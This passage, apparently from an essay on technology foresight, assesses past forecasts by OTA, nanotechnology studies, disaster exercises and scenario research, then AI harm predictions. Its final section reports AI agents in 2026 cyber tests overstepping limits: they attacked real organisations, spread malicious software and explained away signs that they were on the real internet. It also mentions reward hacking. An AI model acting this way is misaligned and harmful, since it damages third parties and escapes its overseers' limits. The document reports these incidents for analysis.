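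Sackman criticized the Delphi method without scoring its forecasts, and acknowledged that the poor quality of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven". Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys since 1971. When it later reviewed the early ones, it found that about two-thirds of the expected developments had occurred at least partly within a few decades. A later check of parts of Britain's 1994 survey found that the experts had been too optimistic about dates. These results are better than Sackman's criticism might suggest, but they too are about technical developments rather than harms.

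Convergence in a Delphi survey may be a bigger problem when the subject is harm. If one person on a panel of 15 thinks of a harm that nobody else has considered, it will probably get few votes and disappear before the last round. A developer that runs such a survey should therefore keep the full list from the first round, because a harm with one vote may be the only one its engineers haven't already thought of.

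### The Office of Technology Assessment

Technology assessments come closer to testing whether people can name harms. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early indications of the probable benefits and harms of new technology. OTA also gave Congress its own experts. In 1963, a senator had complained that committees often got their expert advice from the scientists who had designed a program and would spend the money.

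According to the Congressional Research Service, OTA produced about 750 documents, including full assessments, background papers and case studies. Many people found them comprehensive and balanced. Critics said the reports were too slow for the pace of legislation, some were biased, and OTA was inconsistent in identifying ethical and social implications. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 during a wider effort to shrink the government, and opponents argued that other organizations could do its work. The law that created OTA remains in force. The House approved $6 million in 2019 to revive OTA, but the final budget did not include the money.

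These arguments were mostly about OTA's speed, cost and fairness, and no well-known study has scored all of its reports against later events. A researcher could score a sample by picking 50 reports at random from OTA Archive's *OTA Publications*, which arranges them by year and topic, and having readers extract every warning before anyone looks up the outcomes. Comparing the warnings with the outcomes would measure precision. Measuring recall would also require a list of the harms those technologies caused, written by people who had not read the reports.

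Individual reports can still show which harms a careful assessment could name. Enough time has passed to check two of OTA's reports on computers. They probably make OTA look better than average, though, because computing was by far the easiest field in Albright's review.

#### Computer networks, 1981

OTA published *Computer-Based National Information Systems* in September 1981, a month after IBM launched its first personal computer. Pool was on the advisory panel. Some of the report's warnings closely match later events.

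The analysts worried about political mailing lists that combined information on people's religious beliefs, income, memberships and donations. Campaigns could use these lists to predict who would support a candidate, and the people on them often didn't know the lists existed. The analysts compared such a list to a political dossier. In 2018, the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data for use in political campaigns on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to this.

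They also warned that interconnected computers could fail together. Their example was a breakdown of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in which bad data from one machine spread through the network and stopped all traffic. The fault was in the software meant to contain failures. Protective software also caused a widespread failure in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals.

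The analysts expected that computers processing government benefit applications in bulk might handle normal ones quickly but reject unusual ones because of assumptions hidden in the code. From 2015, Australia's government used averaged income data to accuse welfare recipients of owing money. The averages were often wrong for people with irregular work, and the government later conceded that the method had no lawful basis.

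In 1976, the Supreme Court ruled that bank records belonged to the bank, partly because customers chose to have an account. The Office of Technology Assessment later questioned whether using such services would still be voluntary once people needed computers to live comfortably. The Court used much the same reasoning in 2018 when it required police to get a warrant for records of a phone's past locations, noting that people can hardly avoid carrying a phone.

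*Computer-Based National Information Systems* (Lewis, 2005), a student paper, called the report's concerns "amazingly accurate". This is one reader's impression, and it predates several of these events. A report that raised so many possibilities was also bound to get some right. But the ARPANET and benefits warnings explain how harm could occur as well as expressing a general fear, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

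The report also contains mistakes. The analysts expected most computers to connect to a network by the end of the 1980s, which took about a decade longer. They foresaw that linking many computers would create new weaknesses, and they listed extortion among the threats. But they expected operating systems to become harder to break into as designers made security a main goal, and they overestimated how much security designers would build in.

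The most important omissions are the harms ordinary users do to each other. The summary and the chapters on privacy, security and constitutional rights mainly cover governments, companies and criminals, and contain almost nothing about online harassment or false rumors that users pass on to millions of others. The analysts foresaw that cheap distribution would let many more people publish. But their main worries about free speech were censorship, monopoly and surveillance, and they wanted as much expression as possible.

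The scope of the study partly explains these gaps. OTA listed cultural effects and people's "psychological self-image" among the long-term consequences of computers, but left detailed study of them for later. It did so even though the advisory panel also included Sherry Turkle, who went on to spend decades studying how people become attached to machines.

#### Federal records, 1986

For *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy*, OTA asked federal agencies what they were doing with personal data. The agencies reported 539 record systems containing 3.5 billion records. They checked the quality of only about 13% of their systems. They also ran computer matches, which compare two sets of records to find fraud, such as benefit claims that don't fit a person's tax return. Only 3 of 37 reported weighing the costs and benefits before a match.

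The Privacy Act of 1974 generally required agencies to get a person's consent before using their information for a new purpose, but it made an exception for any "routine use". Neither Congress nor the White House budget office had explained what that term meant, so agencies used the exception for many kinds of exchange. The law's drafters had been thinking of individual records, mostly on paper, and had not envisioned agencies exchanging entire systems of records.

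The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress several options, including new controls on matching and an independent data protection board. It warned that doing nothing would in effect endorse a national database. In 1988, Congress passed a law that required written agreements for many matches and gave people a chance to respond before they lost benefits, but it did not create the board.

The warning drew attention again after 2025, when the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) sought access to records across the government. In October 2026, a federal judge ruled that the government's personnel office had illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The judge found no credible explanation of why DOGE needed personal information to modernize the office.

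In *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) describe how the government then began sharing other agencies' data with immigration enforcement. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against such sharing. Another privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has sued over a plan to give state election officials access to data on hundreds of millions of Americans. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that no law allows this, but it presents only one side of the case.

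This is hard to score. OTA's analysts thought the national database was forming "rapidly". Whether they were right at the time or about 40 years early depends on how closely agencies have to link their files before the result counts as a national database.

Opinion surveys from the period had already found that about half of Americans considered computers a threat to privacy, so identifying the general worry took no expertise. The report added details, such as the loophole in the law and the records that nobody checked, which gave Congress specific problems to fix. OTA found most of these problems by surveying what agencies were already doing, which is closer to an audit than to prediction.

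### Nanotechnology

The effort to assess nanotechnology before its harms appeared is probably the best-funded of its kind so far. Toxicologists, ethicists and social scientists were studying the technology in the early 2000s, when many of its products were still in laboratories.

In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous. They paid special attention to carbon nanotubes, because some are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibers. They saw no realistic prospect of tiny self-copying machines that might consume the living world, a popular fear at the time.

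Animal experiments supported the comparison with asbestos. In 2008, researchers reported that long nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation when injected into the abdomens of mice, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2013, the US institute for workplace safety research recommended a limit of one microgram of nanotubes per cubic meter of air. The next year, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type as possibly causing cancer in people.

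Nobody has yet shown that nanotubes caused a worker's cancer. The precautions may have worked, or too few people may have breathed in enough of the material. It is also too early to be sure, because any asbestos-like disease could take decades to appear.

Other evidence of harm is weaker. In 2009, Chinese doctors described seven women who developed serious lung disease after working with a spray coating. Two of them died. The doctors found nanoparticles in the women's lungs, but the workroom's ventilation had failed, and fumes may have caused the damage instead.

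There was also a clear false alarm in 2006, when about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom sealant called Magic Nano. News reports treated them as possible victims of nanotechnology until government scientists found that the product contained no nanoparticles.

The early work changed some practices. The advice on nanotubes came while production was still small, the stage at which Collingridge thought people would know too little to act. Since 2013, the European Union has required labels on cosmetics that contain nanomaterials. The changes to human nature that many ethicists focused on have not happened.

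Assessors may also have focused too much on what was new. In 2022, the European Union banned titanium dioxide as a food additive because regulators could no longer rule out that its particles, some of them nano-sized, damage DNA. Manufacturers had been putting it in food for decades before nanotechnology became a concern.

The best warnings in these cases, like Clark's 1922 letter about leaded gasoline, were about hazards that people already understood, appearing in a new place or on a larger scale. Nanotubes resembled asbestos, and linked databases resembled the filing systems that had worried Congress in the 1960s. Assessors did much worse when people used a technology to create a new kind of social life, as they later did with social media. This pattern comes from a handful of cases chosen with hindsight, so it is a reason to search familiar hazards first, but it doesn't establish a rule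 about what people can foresee.

| Case | What people named | What happened | What they missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, 1876 to the Second World War | A network linking homes and businesses | The network grew much as Bell described | Social effects were hard to predict and often ran in opposite directions |
| National Data Center, 1960s | Misuse of a central store of personal data | The government never built it, but agencies later linked their own files | A similar database could form without a central building or a vote |
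| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 100 inventions, not the harms they might cause | Fewer than half arrived on time, but about 80% did in computing | The score doesn't cover harms |
| OTA on computer networks, 1981 | Political profiling, cascading failures, unfair automated decisions, extortion | All of these occurred | Harassment and false rumors among users; too much optimism about secure software |
| OTA on federal records, 1986 | A national database formed by linking files, weak oversight, a loophole in the law | A partial reform in 1988; a judge found illegal sharing of records in 2026 | "Rapidly" was too vague to score |
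| Nanotechnology, from about 2000 | Asbestos-like nanotubes, toxic particles, self-copying machines, altered humans | Nanotubes harmed animals; nobody has confirmed cancer in workers; the more exotic harms have not appeared | Possible harm from an old food additive; the full record may take decades |

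## What scenario exercises caught, and what they do to judgment

Governments often rehearse disasters, and three of their rehearsals came shortly before a real disaster of much the same kind. Unlike old technology assessments, these cases let us examine whether people who had rehearsed a disaster coped better when it came. Psychologists have separately tested how scenarios affect people's probability estimates, with less encouraging results.

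### Hurricane Pam, 2004

In September 1998, Hurricane Georges was heading for Louisiana but turned away at the last moment. Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, and the near miss showed emergency planners how badly prepared the region was. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, reports that in August 2000 Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan. The work stopped and started until FEMA found enough money in 2004.

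Planners normally write a plan and then test it with an exercise. With only six weeks to prepare, the planners of a July 2004 exercise in Baton Rouge instead had about 300 officials write the plan as they worked through an imaginary hurricane called Pam. Pam was a slow storm, with winds that FEMA's announcement, *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), put at 120 miles per hour. It sent water over the levees, flooded New Orleans to a depth of 10 to 20 feet and killed about 60,000 people.

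Katrina struck on August 29, 2005. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006) compared the two storms for the Senate, using figures available five months after Katrina.

| | Pam (imagined) | Katrina (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| In public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Buildings destroyed | 233,986 | 250,000 homes |
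| Medical facilities | 15% of hospitals affected across 13 parishes | All those in New Orleans affected |
| Levees | Water flowed over them | They broke |
| Left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths | 61,290 | 1,100 in Louisiana, with over 3,000 people missing |

The first three estimates were good, but the death toll was far too high. The Senate committee's final report, *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), put the total at more than 1,500, about a fortieth of the exercise's estimate. Beriwal, whose company ran the exercise, attributes much of the high evacuation rate to weather forecasts and news coverage, but thinks officials also acted with Pam's death toll in mind. Even if that is true, evacuation can't explain the whole difference. If 64% of people stay in Pam and 10–20% stay in Katrina, Katrina has three to six times fewer people in its path, but its death toll was about 40 times lower.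 Katrina also moved faster than Pam and passed about 15 miles east of the city.

The exercise revealed few dangers that officials didn't already know about. FEMA had reported in 2002 that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transportation. But participants did discover that nobody had a plan for schooling some 250,000 displaced children, and they began to write one before Katrina displaced about 247,000 children.

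At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, participants also decided that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before a storm arrived. The city's emergency chief told them New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the buses, and the contractor delivered the draft transportation plan two days before Katrina hit. FEMA had postponed an earlier workshop, in September 2004, because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel.

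Participants in the exercise proposed a two-stage rescue plan. Rescuers would take people from flooded houses to the nearest high ground and go straight back for more. Other teams would then move the survivors to medical stations. During Katrina, rescuers saved thousands of people by carrying out the first stage, but nobody had organized the second, so many survivors waited for days on dry ground without food or water.

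The scenario left out some of the worst problems. FEMA thought the original proposal cost too much, so state officials cut pre-storm evacuation, which other plans already covered. They also left out the possibility that the levees might break, according to the chair's opening statement in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006). Security, communications and the question of who was in command had been put off to later workshops, which had not been held when Katrina arrived. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports a senator's statement that FEMA's director, the governor and the mayor, who would have to make the decisions, did not take part.

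### Exercise Cygnus, 2016

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, health services, local emergency groups and prisons spent three days responding to an imaginary flu pandemic. It was in its seventh week, would affect up to half the population and could kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. A vaccine was on order but had not arrived.

The official report, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Some plans referred to organizations that no longer existed. Officials considered mass burials and rationing of hospital care with little idea of how the public would react. Local responders doubted that care homes could cope if hospitals moved patients into them to free up beds. In spring 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people to care homes within a month, many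 without a COVID-19 test.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in 2024, traces what happened to the 22 lessons from Cygnus. A ministerial committee discussed the exercise in February 2017, had officials set up a board to follow up, and never met again. The board itself did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

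Four months later, the government told Parliament that it had acted on all 22 recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). Both statements could be true, since the government can act on a recommendation without completing it. The completed work included a draft pandemic bill, which ministers adapted when they needed emergency powers in 2020.

Because Cygnus began in week seven, participants could not practice stopping the virus early. The Inquiry found that no exercise in the UK had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown for a pandemic.

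Yet other officials had already discussed part of the answer. In February 2016, a smaller exercise called Alice imagined an outbreak of MERS, which, like COVID-19, is caused by a coronavirus. Participants asked for a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled MERS the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and for a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the work, and nobody completed either document. No one in the department considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might halt a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

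Some of the most useful preparation for the pandemic came unexpectedly from planning to leave the European Union. That work took staff away from pandemic planning, but it also left the government with about 15,000 extra people it could redeploy and a better understanding of its medical supply chains. One minister told the Inquiry that this had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19. The Inquiry was more critical, pointing out that the government could prepare for one emergency only by neglecting another.

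### Crimson Contagion, 2019

In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day exercise with 12 states, 87 hospitals and 19 federal departments and agencies. In the scenario, tourists had caught a new strain of bird flu in China and carried it home. The exercise began 47 days after the first American case, when forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

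HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a government unsure who could do what. HHS was officially in charge but had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. American factories couldn't make enough masks, syringes or drugs, and every other country would be trying to buy them too. States weren't sure how to ask for help, and schools closing at different times added to the confusion.

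Nearly all of this happened again in 2020. HuffPost, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. But officials had only about five months to act after the exercise, and almost no time after the report, which HHS dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. Nobody could have built a mask industry in five months, but officials could have settled who was in charge. They didn't do so until March 2020, when the White House gave FEMA the lead. The White House also paid for much of the response under the main disaster-relief law, which participants in the exercise hadn't been sure they could use for a pandemic.

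The scenario was easier than the real pandemic in some respects. The government had a stockpiled vaccine that didn't match the imaginary virus but could serve as a first dose, and one class of antiviral drugs worked. In early 2020, doctors had no COVID-19 vaccine and no proven antiviral. The exercise also began, as Cygnus did, after the virus had spread widely, so participants didn't have to find the first cases. In February 2020, American health officials struggled to find the first COVID-19 cases because their test kits were faulty.

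### How much these three cases can prove

Like the histories of asbestos and leaded gasoline, these three cases start from a disaster, so they can't show how often scenario exercises anticipate real events. There is also no comparable city that faced Katrina without the Pam exercise, so we can't isolate the exercise's effect.

These cases are better evidence about what happens after an exercise. Officials used the parts they had finished, such as the rescue method and the draft bill, and went without the parts they had put off. The organizers of each exercise also left something out, usually for sensible reasons like cost or time. The two pandemic exercises started mid-pandemic, when hospitals were under the most strain, so they skipped the earlier weeks, when governments had the most options.

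An AI company could easily do the same. Suppose the makers of the companion chatbot rehearse a leak of users' secrets, and the exercise opens with a journalist calling about it. The team will practice apologizing, notifying users and shutting down servers, but it won't discover that nobody was watching for unusual downloads in the three weeks before the call.

### Why Tetlock's experts reached 158%

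Spending a day imagining a leak may also distort a team's sense of how likely one is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by having political experts work through scenarios about the possible breakup of Canada and the future of Japan's economy.

Bryan Caplan's *Mind Wide Open* summarizes the results. Before the exercise, experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome must occur. After the Canadian scenarios, the average total was 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate as well as less consistent.

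The effect was strongest among specialists whom Tetlock called "foxes". Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that foxes draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, while "hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything. Foxes were generally the better forecasters in Tetlock's research. But they took each scenario for the breakup of Canada seriously, while hedgehogs who thought a breakup was absurd dismissed the scenarios.

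Splitting a possibility into vivid parts can raise the probability people give it, even if they learn nothing new. Someone asked whether Canada will break up might say 30%, leaving 70% for its staying together. Suppose a consultant then describes four kinds of breakup. In one, Quebec leaves and the Atlantic provinces stay with Ontario. In another, Alberta moves toward the United States. Each story is easy to picture and hard to rule out, so the person gives each one 22%, or 88% in all. Nobody has told a story about Canada staying together, so that estimate remains at 70%, and the total is 158%. Tetlock attributes this to the difficulty of keeping other possibilities in mind as the stories become more specific.

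Dividing every figure by 1.58, which turns a 40% estimate into about 25%, corrects the total but not the distortion in the individual estimates. In the invented example, the chance that Canada stays together falls from 70% to 44%, and the chance of a breakup rises from 30% to 56%, so the person now expects Canada to break up. It would be better to write down the estimates before the exercise and require a reason for every change.

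After a scenario exercise, participants go back to jobs in which they have to decide what to spend money on. They will use some sense of the odds to decide, even if the organizers didn't ask them for probabilities.

### A tournament in which scenario training helped

A later experiment, which Tetlock helped run, seems to point the other way. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister by the end of 2011. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned them to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

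The researchers scored every forecast by how far it was from what happened, so lower scores were better. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scored 0.02 if it occurred and 1.62 if it didn't, which penalized confident mistakes heavily. People with scenario training did better than people with none, and people with probability training did better still.

The gains were modest. Among people who worked alone, the average score for forecasts made in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better). For a yes-or-no question, either gain is roughly equivalent to raising the probability given to the correct answer from 53% to 55%. The training was still worthwhile, because it took only 45 minutes and the gain was spread over eight months of forecasts.

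The advantage of probability training over scenario training is less certain. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed the first year's results using only people who had answered more than 30 questions. Scenario training improved their scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, which is no real difference. The researchers combined the two courses in the second year, so the later results can't separate their effects.

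Scenarios helped here but hurt in Tetlock's earlier study, most likely because the course taught people to avoid the mistake he had found. It encouraged them to imagine more futures and challenge their assumptions, but warned them not to give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. It also told them not to predict too much change, which is tempting after imagining a lot of it, and to consider the best and worst cases before settling on a sensible range between them.

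The format of the contest helped too. Most questions had only two possible answers, so a forecaster who gave Berlusconi a 40% chance of leaving had automatically given him a 60% chance of staying, and the total couldn't reach 158%. Forecasters also saw their scores, which participants in a corporate workshop almost never do. Mellers and colleagues didn't test these features separately, so nobody knows which mattered most.

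The contest is only a partial guide to forecasting harm from AI. Its questions stayed open for an average of about three months and had clear answers, whereas a chatbot's effect on friendships might take years to appear and be hard to measure. The forecasters also estimated the chances of events that someone else had listed, and nobody tested whether scenario training would have helped them think of an event that wasn't on the list.

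### What the premortem experiments measured

The premortem is meant to help people think of such events. Its often-quoted 30% gain traces back to an experiment in Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's *Back to the Future* (1989). They asked people to explain past or future events, with outcomes that were either certain or uncertain. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when told the outcome was certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference.

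The experiment therefore supports one part of the premortem, the leader's announcement that the project has definitely failed. But the 30% refers only to the number of reasons, and the researchers couldn't have checked whether the reasons were correct because the events were hypothetical.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others criticized the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, or did none of these. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than any alternative did.

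Lower confidence is useful if teams are too confident, as they often are. But the experiment didn't establish how good the plan was, so we can't tell whether the lower confidence was more accurate. A premortem might also make people doubt an excellent plan. Gallop and Bischoff's experiment remains the better evidence on whether premortems produce ideas worth having.

The premortem and Tetlock's scenarios probably work in much the same way. Explaining how an event could happen helps people list more possible causes, but it also makes the event feel more likely, which makes its probability harder to estimate.

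### Naming, estimating or preparing?

The evidence that these methods help people identify harms is fairly good for premortems and weaker for large exercises. Pam and Cygnus mostly gave officials a clearer view of dangers they already knew about. The exceptions, such as the displaced schoolchildren, came up when someone had to work out who would do what on a particular day. This is a reason to make exercises concrete and include the people who would do the work.

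Scenarios make estimates worse unless someone guards against it. The tournament suggests that doing so can take little effort, but a developer can't simply copy the rule that everything must add up to 100%. That rule applies to outcomes that exclude each other, and a chatbot can leak secrets and damage friendships in the same year. A more suitable check is to estimate the chance of a broad harm before splitting it up. If the team first gives a leak by any route a 10% chance and then gives five separate routes 8% each, it has to explain the difference, because both answers can be right only if the routes overlap almost completely. The team should also find out how often similar companies have had leaks, because that figure doesn't depend on how vivid the scenario was.

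Preparing is the task with the best evidence from real disasters, though no controlled trial supports it. Participants in Pam designed a rescue method that crews used a year later, and the draft bill after Cygnus saved time when ministers had little. In both cases, someone turned an idea from the exercise into a procedure or document that people who weren't there could use. A company that ends its exercise with a list of lessons still has to do this, and should give each item an owner, a budget and a date before the participants go home.

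## What AI foresight has got right and wrong so far

Researchers have published lists of AI's possible harms since at least 2018, so some predictions are now old enough to compare with events. As with the older histories, the best-known cases are a poor basis for calculating recall or precision, but they can show whether anyone predicted a harm, how well they judged its size and whether the warning helped anyone prepare.

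### Influence campaigns and medical spam

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how people might misuse AI within about five years. Among other things, they expected propagandists to automate disinformation and tailor it to individuals. In 2019 OpenAI, whose staff had helped write the report, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, partly because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news.

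OpenAI's *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns* describes a workshop that OpenAI and two university research centers held in October 2021 for 30 disinformation researchers, machine learning experts and policy analysts. The resulting report made fairly specific predictions. Language models would make campaigns cheaper, which would attract new operators, including companies that sell propaganda as a service. The models would also help propagandists write convincingly in languages they knew poorly. Campaigns could stop posting the same text everywhere, a habit that had helped investigators catch them.

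By then OpenAI had built many of its defenses around propaganda and malware. But OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some were advertising dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and had thought of other kinds but not expected them to be so common.

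Medical spam had been filling email inboxes for years, and anyone who ran a spam filter could probably have named it as a possible harm in a few minutes. At least part of OpenAI's mistake was therefore in estimating the risks, because it prepared for the more dramatic harm and gave too little weight to spam.

As a precaution, OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

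Two years later, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five campaigns that had used its models. Two came from Russia, and one each from China, Iran and a commercial company in Israel. The workshop's predictions about methods held up well. A company was selling propaganda, and all five campaigns produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. Some also used the models to reply to their own posts, much as OpenAI had feared in 2022.

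But none of the five attracted much of an audience. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, and none scored above 2. A campaign at that level posts on several platforms without reaching genuine communities. Meta similarly reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including groups of hackers, scammers and propagandists. These groups were mostly adding AI to work they already did. OpenAI found no sign that its models had given the hackers new offensive abilities.

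In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a more successful campaign, in which Russian operators set up a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5 and had not disrupted one at that level before. Some of the campaign's claims spread so widely that officials denied them.

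AI seems to have played a minor role in this success. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the center's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but mostly they used it to write reports to a superior, and people who write such reports have a reason to exaggerate their success.

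An Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed at the same time used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. It also posted AI-written comments on social media, which drew little attention. In this case, the long articles that OpenAI had first worried about did better than the short posts it had come to consider more dangerous. The 2022 pilot had shown that a length limit was a poor safeguard, but not that long articles were harmless.

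The workshop's participants described propagandists' methods well. There is much less evidence for the broader fear that AI-written propaganda would overwhelm public debate. But OpenAI can see only what people do on its own service, so a government that runs an openly available model on its own computers would not appear in these reports unless it also used ChatGPT.

### Attachment and sexual images

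The fear that people would become too attached to chatbots is decades older than today's chatbots. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. He was disturbed by how quickly people confided in it. In 1976 he wrote that even brief contact with such a program could cause powerful delusions in quite normal people.

In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a taxonomy of 21 risks. They warned that people might come to think of a conversational system as human, trust it too much and rely on it in unsafe ways. In discussing bad medical advice, they cited a 2020 trial in which a chatbot built on GPT-3 replied "I think you should" when a tester posing as a patient asked whether to kill themselves.

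In early 2023, a little over a year after the taxonomy appeared, a Belgian man killed himself after about six weeks of conversations with a companion chatbot called Eliza. In February 2024, a 14-year-old in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company.

Many more lawsuits have followed. In October 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages. Courts will find it hard to decide how much a chatbot contributed to a death, because people already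 in distress may be more likely to confide in one.

Weidinger and colleagues named this kind of harm early enough for a developer to act, but they didn't estimate how many people it would affect. In October 2025, six months after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this amounts to about 1.2 million people. Nobody could have worked out that number in 2021, because nobody knew how many people would use such a product. A developer could still have calculated how many people would be affected at various rates and numbers of users.

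Foresight contributed less to the warnings about nonconsensual sexual images, because people were already making such images. In late 2017, a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos in which AI had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Nonconsensual pornography made up 96% of the fake videos found online in 2019 by Deeptrace, a company that tracked them, although much of the public discussion after the Reddit posts was about fake videos of politicians.

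The images have since become much easier to make. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, for sexualized versions of photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Victims and researchers had by then been describing this kind of abuse for eight years, so Grok's developers could have learned about it without a foresight exercise. But they might have needed one to think through what would happen when anyone could request such an image by replying to someone's photograph.

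### AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, tried to anticipate the harms of AI agents when such systems were still rare. They considered a system more agentic the more it worked out for itself how to reach a goal, acted without a person in between, pursued a measurable objective and planned over long periods. They correctly expected companies to keep building and releasing such systems even without a technical breakthrough, because profit, military rivalry and prestige encouraged it and few rules prevented it. This was less obvious in 2023 than it seems now.

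It is too early to judge most of the harms they listed, such as the gradual loss of people's collective control over important decisions. But they also discussed reward hacking, in which a system achieves its measured objective in a way its designers didn't intend. In their example, an AI system that learned to maximize its score in a boat-racing game drove in circles and never finished the race. They worried about what similar behavior might do in finance, health care or law.

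In 2026, AI agents did serious harm while developers were testing them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a Claude model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organization's computers. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises.

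In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and then broke into a security company. In a third, it broke into a real organization's systems, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed.

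Anthropic at first thought that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. In September, after studying the records more closely, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had recklessly kept trying to finish the task. When Anthropic simulated part of the malicious software incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

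Chan and colleagues had described something close to a model that pursues its assigned goal by harmful and unintended means. But they didn't mention that the separation between the test and the internet might fail, as it did. They recommended small studies and simulations to learn about a system's effects before its release, but didn't discuss whether a study might itself cause harm.

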